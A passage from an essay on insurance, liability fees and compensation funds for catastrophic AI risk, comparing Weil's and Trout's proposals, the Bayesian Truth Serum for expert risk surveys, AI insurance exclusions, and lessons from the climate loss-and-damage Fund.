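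Finally, a huge award would show that a company had taken too much risk, but not which risk it should have reduced. Trout suspects that some companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil considers the lack of specific guidance an advantage, because companies know more about their systems than the government does and can decide whether to add safeguards or wait six months for better tools. This is a good argument for letting companies choose their safety measures, but it doesn't address Trout's concern that some would spend on lawyers instead.

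The rule can also run into the judgment-proof problem it is meant to solve. In the earlier example, a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so its expected uninsurable loss is $100 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 10 percent, the company would owe $1 trillion after one and could pay only a tenth of it.

### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes collecting the money before anything goes wrong. Under a compulsory "AI Disaster Insurance Program", the government would take over developers' liability for disasters too large for private insurers. In return, developers would pay a fee for every large training run. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations in the run adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, a fair fee would be $1 billion. The expected cost is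 the same as under Weil's rule, but developers would pay whether or not a near miss occurred.

A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely it is. The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but want a low fee. The agency can't simply reward accurate answers, because nobody can check the estimated probability of a disaster that has not happened. Trout therefore proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004:

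1. The agency asks a question with a few possible answers, such as whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a given disaster.
2. Each expert answers and also predicts how many of the others will choose each answer.
3. The agency compares the actual share of each answer with the predicted share.
4. Experts earn more if their own answer was more common than predicted, and if their predictions about the others were accurate.

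The reward for an expert's own answer is the logarithm of a ratio, the actual share of experts who gave that answer divided by the typical predicted share. Suppose 40 percent of the experts answer yes, but they typically predicted 20 percent. Those who answered yes score $\ln(0.4/0.2) \approx 0.69$, and those who answered no score $\ln(0.6/0.8) \approx -0.29$.

This rewards honesty because people can infer something about what others think from their own opinions. An expert who has noticed a dangerous flaw will expect some colleagues to have noticed it too, and will expect those who missed it to underestimate how many are worried. The expert therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and does best by answering yes. This holds only if most of the others answer honestly.

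Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents and leave out a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. A developer's answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, so it would have no reason to play down the danger unless developers colluded. The agency would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Developers could also reveal how dangerous they think a model is without revealing how it works.

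The method brings out what experts honestly believe, but those beliefs can still be wrong, and experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk from AI. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fee would also fail to reward care if the survey covered only a model's size, because a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one with an equally large model. Trout criticises the old American nuclear indemnity fees for the same reason. They depended on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more carefully. To avoid this, the agency would have to ask about individual developers or particular safeguards.

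Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. Developers give money to the projects they find useful, and the government tops up each project's funding until it equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give 1 million dollars, the project receives $(1+1+1+1)^2 = 16$ million, of which the government pays 12 million. If one developer gives 4 million, the project receives $(\sqrt{4})^2 = 4$ million and no public money. The scheme favours research that several developers need but none would fund alone.

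### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance can make people careless because someone else pays for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. But insurers can also inspect their customers, set conditions and charge more for dangerous behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which effect is stronger in different industries. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, although the article states that the company did not fund the research.

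Insurers have a mixed record of preventing losses. American car insurers paid for crash tests before the government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. One group of drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30 percent safer. But cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped companies hide damaging information after an attack. Insurers also struggled with asbestos, which made people ill decades after exposure, when it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.

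Trout concludes that insurers prevent most harm when they specialise in one industry, face large losses themselves and cover customers whose liability is clear. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have the best record. Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
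| Minimum cover | About 100 million dollars | 2 billion dollars or more |
| Risks | Mostly small accidents, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers that the developer does not own |

The first version would change little, because the biggest companies would insure themselves and insurers would exclude catastrophes. The second would probably lead to a single specialised insurer. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the cover, but the market would probably fail above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government could force insurers to cover the risk jointly.

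The article partly reverses Trout's earlier view that developers' inability to pay is the main problem. Insurers could provide at most about 20 billion dollars of cover, while companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet have assets worth hundreds of billions. Trout now gives more weight to overconfident founders, the race for customers and the temptation to let rivals pay for safety research. This argument is convincing for a 20-billion-dollar accident. For a 10-trillion-dollar loss, even the largest company could not pay the full damages, and 2 billion dollars of insurance would cover 0.02 percent.

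The benefit of such insurance would therefore have to come from prevention. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also supports compulsory insurance, but warns that an insurer has little reason to price a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, and would keep punitive damages for near misses. He argues that insurance against ordinary accidents would still make catastrophes less likely because many of the same precautions prevent both. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, exposed weakened safeguards and poor containment, which could also lead to much worse harm.

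Weil prefers insurers to the licensed private auditors proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. Developers would choose and pay those auditors, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An auditor that approved a dangerous model might lose its reputation, but an insurer that covered one would also have to pay claims.

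Making developers responsible for one another's accidents could also encourage prevention, because each would have a reason to watch its rivals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which the other developers pay whatever damages the responsible company can't, with riskier companies paying more. The scheme resembles the nuclear industry's shared payments, but it would use a formula to estimate risk from factors such as computing power and AI revenue.

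### Insurers are excluding AI

But insurers have been cutting back their cover for AI accidents. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 still expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen by then. By November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells risk data to insurers, so she gains from their uncertainty. But John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, has also warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

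Insurers still sell special policies for small, measurable losses such as those from chatbot errors, and the reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. But when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance had not paid all of a 1.5-billion-dollar copyright settlement.

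In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes government measures to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI rather than slow it. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability leaves potential victims worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth to them.

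### Other countries' losses

Each of these proposals relies on one country's courts, agencies or insurance rules. If the United States adopted them, people elsewhere would benefit from safer models, but none of the fees would go to other governments. The American government could also leave out foreign losses when calculating the fee. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if a catastrophe destroyed output evenly across the world, a fee based only on American losses would be about 260 million dollars instead of 1 billion.

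Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. A legislature could let such a fund pay for defences abroad, but would have little reason to unless other countries bargained for it.

The climate regime's mandate is wider than the Fund's. In Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, states recognise the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage. Cutting emissions averts loss, sea walls and storm warnings minimise it, and the Fund addresses what is left. After an AI catastrophe, money could do little to address the loss, so averting and minimising it would matter much more. Exposed states could ask for four things in advance.

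**Money for defences and emergency capacity.** In the earlier example, a three-day failure of a country's payment system costs 200 million dollars. Suppose a 20-million-dollar backup system would cut the failure to half a day and the loss to about 33 million. It is worth buying if the chance of such a failure during its lifetime is above 12 percent. Nobody has to prove who caused the failure, and much of the equipment would also help after a storm. But a backup can't prevent a catastrophe elsewhere, and defences would be useless against the most extreme outcomes.

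Automatic payments triggered by a measurement, like the islands' sea-level threshold of 1991, are already used for storms. The Caribbean's shared disaster insurance scheme, CCRIF, pays governments, usually within two weeks, when measures such as wind speed and rainfall pass agreed levels. It paid Grenada about 44 million dollars after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, more than twice what the climate Fund provisionally reserved for Nepal. But the measurements can fail to reflect the actual loss. During a drought in Malawi in 2016, a similar African scheme first refused to pay because its model was based on a different kind of maize from the one farmers had planted. It paid about 8 million dollars only after a new survey.

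For AI, the trigger could be a national payment outage lasting more than a day. If the fund also required proof that AI was involved, it would have to wait for an investigation.

**A say in safety rules.** Host states could promise to warn other governments of dangerous incidents, share test results and consult them before companies release especially risky models. This is the only one of the four that could avert a catastrophe, but it would require host states to give up some control. The United States has already objected to anything resembling global governance of AI. Exposed states have some leverage as customers. They could require developers that sell to them to publish the risk assessments Weil wants from insurers. Giving every country a veto would go too far, since a single refusal could again stop everyone.

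**Payment for bearing risk.** If a model imposes a total expected loss of $1 billion on 8 billion people, each is owed about 12 cents, which supports Nozick's worry about the cost of paying everyone individually. Paying governments would be more practical, and a government with 115 million citizens would receive about $14 million.

The sum is far larger if the danger is death. Workers in the earlier example accepted 500 dollars for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At that price, exposing everyone in the world to the same risk would cost 4 trillion dollars. People in poor countries often accept less because they need the money more, so a market price would make it cheapest to endanger the people with the least power to refuse.

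### Does paying become a licence to impose risk?

A developer that has paid into a fund to cover a risk may feel entitled to take it, and its government may agree. Critics can therefore object that the fund in effect sells permission to endanger others. Supporters can reply that having to pay discourages dangerous behaviour. Who is right depends largely on whether the payment rises with the risk.

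Suppose a developer expects a profit of $500 million from releasing a model that imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on other people. A 1 percent levy on its $2 billion of revenue would cost it $20 million, however dangerous the model is. The developer would still release the model, and could claim to have paid its share. A fee equal to the expected loss would make the release unprofitable unless the developer cut that loss by more than half.

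Trout expects flat-rate compensation funds to produce the worst moral hazard, and gives the American oil spill fund as an example. Oil companies pay it a fixed tax per barrel, however careful they are. Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The moral hazard prediction comes from theory, not from evidence that the fund led to more spills.

The evidence from insurance supports both sides. Research on American car insurance has found strong signs of moral hazard, but studies have not found a clear difference in accident rates between states where insurers pay regardless of fault and states with ordinary liability. Among the studies Trout cites, the best evidence for the supporters' reply is Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drilling, which found that companies took better care of the environment when they had to be insured against the damage they might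 do.

Climate finance is a poor test of either claim, because donors to the Fund choose what to give and their payments don't rise with their emissions. Their pledges of 817 million dollars come to about 2 cents for each tonne of fossil carbon dioxide emitted in 2026, far too little to influence anyone's choice of fuel. States created the Fund at COP27 without agreeing to phase down oil and gas, but this doesn't show that the promise of money replaced emission cuts, because the European Union had offered the Fund partly to get deeper cuts.

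Payment can also become a licence in the legal sense. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. Weil objects that such protection gives developers a reason to do only what is required to earn it. They would remain liable under compulsory insurance. In the interview with Filan, Weil also recommends that new AI regulations include a savings clause, which states that following the rules does not take away anyone's right to sue. An AI fund could include a similar clause to preserve claims between states, whereas the climate Fund's disclaimer states only that the arrangement does not involve liability.

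Even if the fee were calculated perfectly, the people at risk might not have agreed to the release. If the release were worth 3 billion dollars to the developer and the fee were 1 billion, the developer would pay and go ahead, even if the countries exposed to the danger would have refused. A higher fee might change the developer's decision, but those countries would have a chance to refuse only if they had a say in it.
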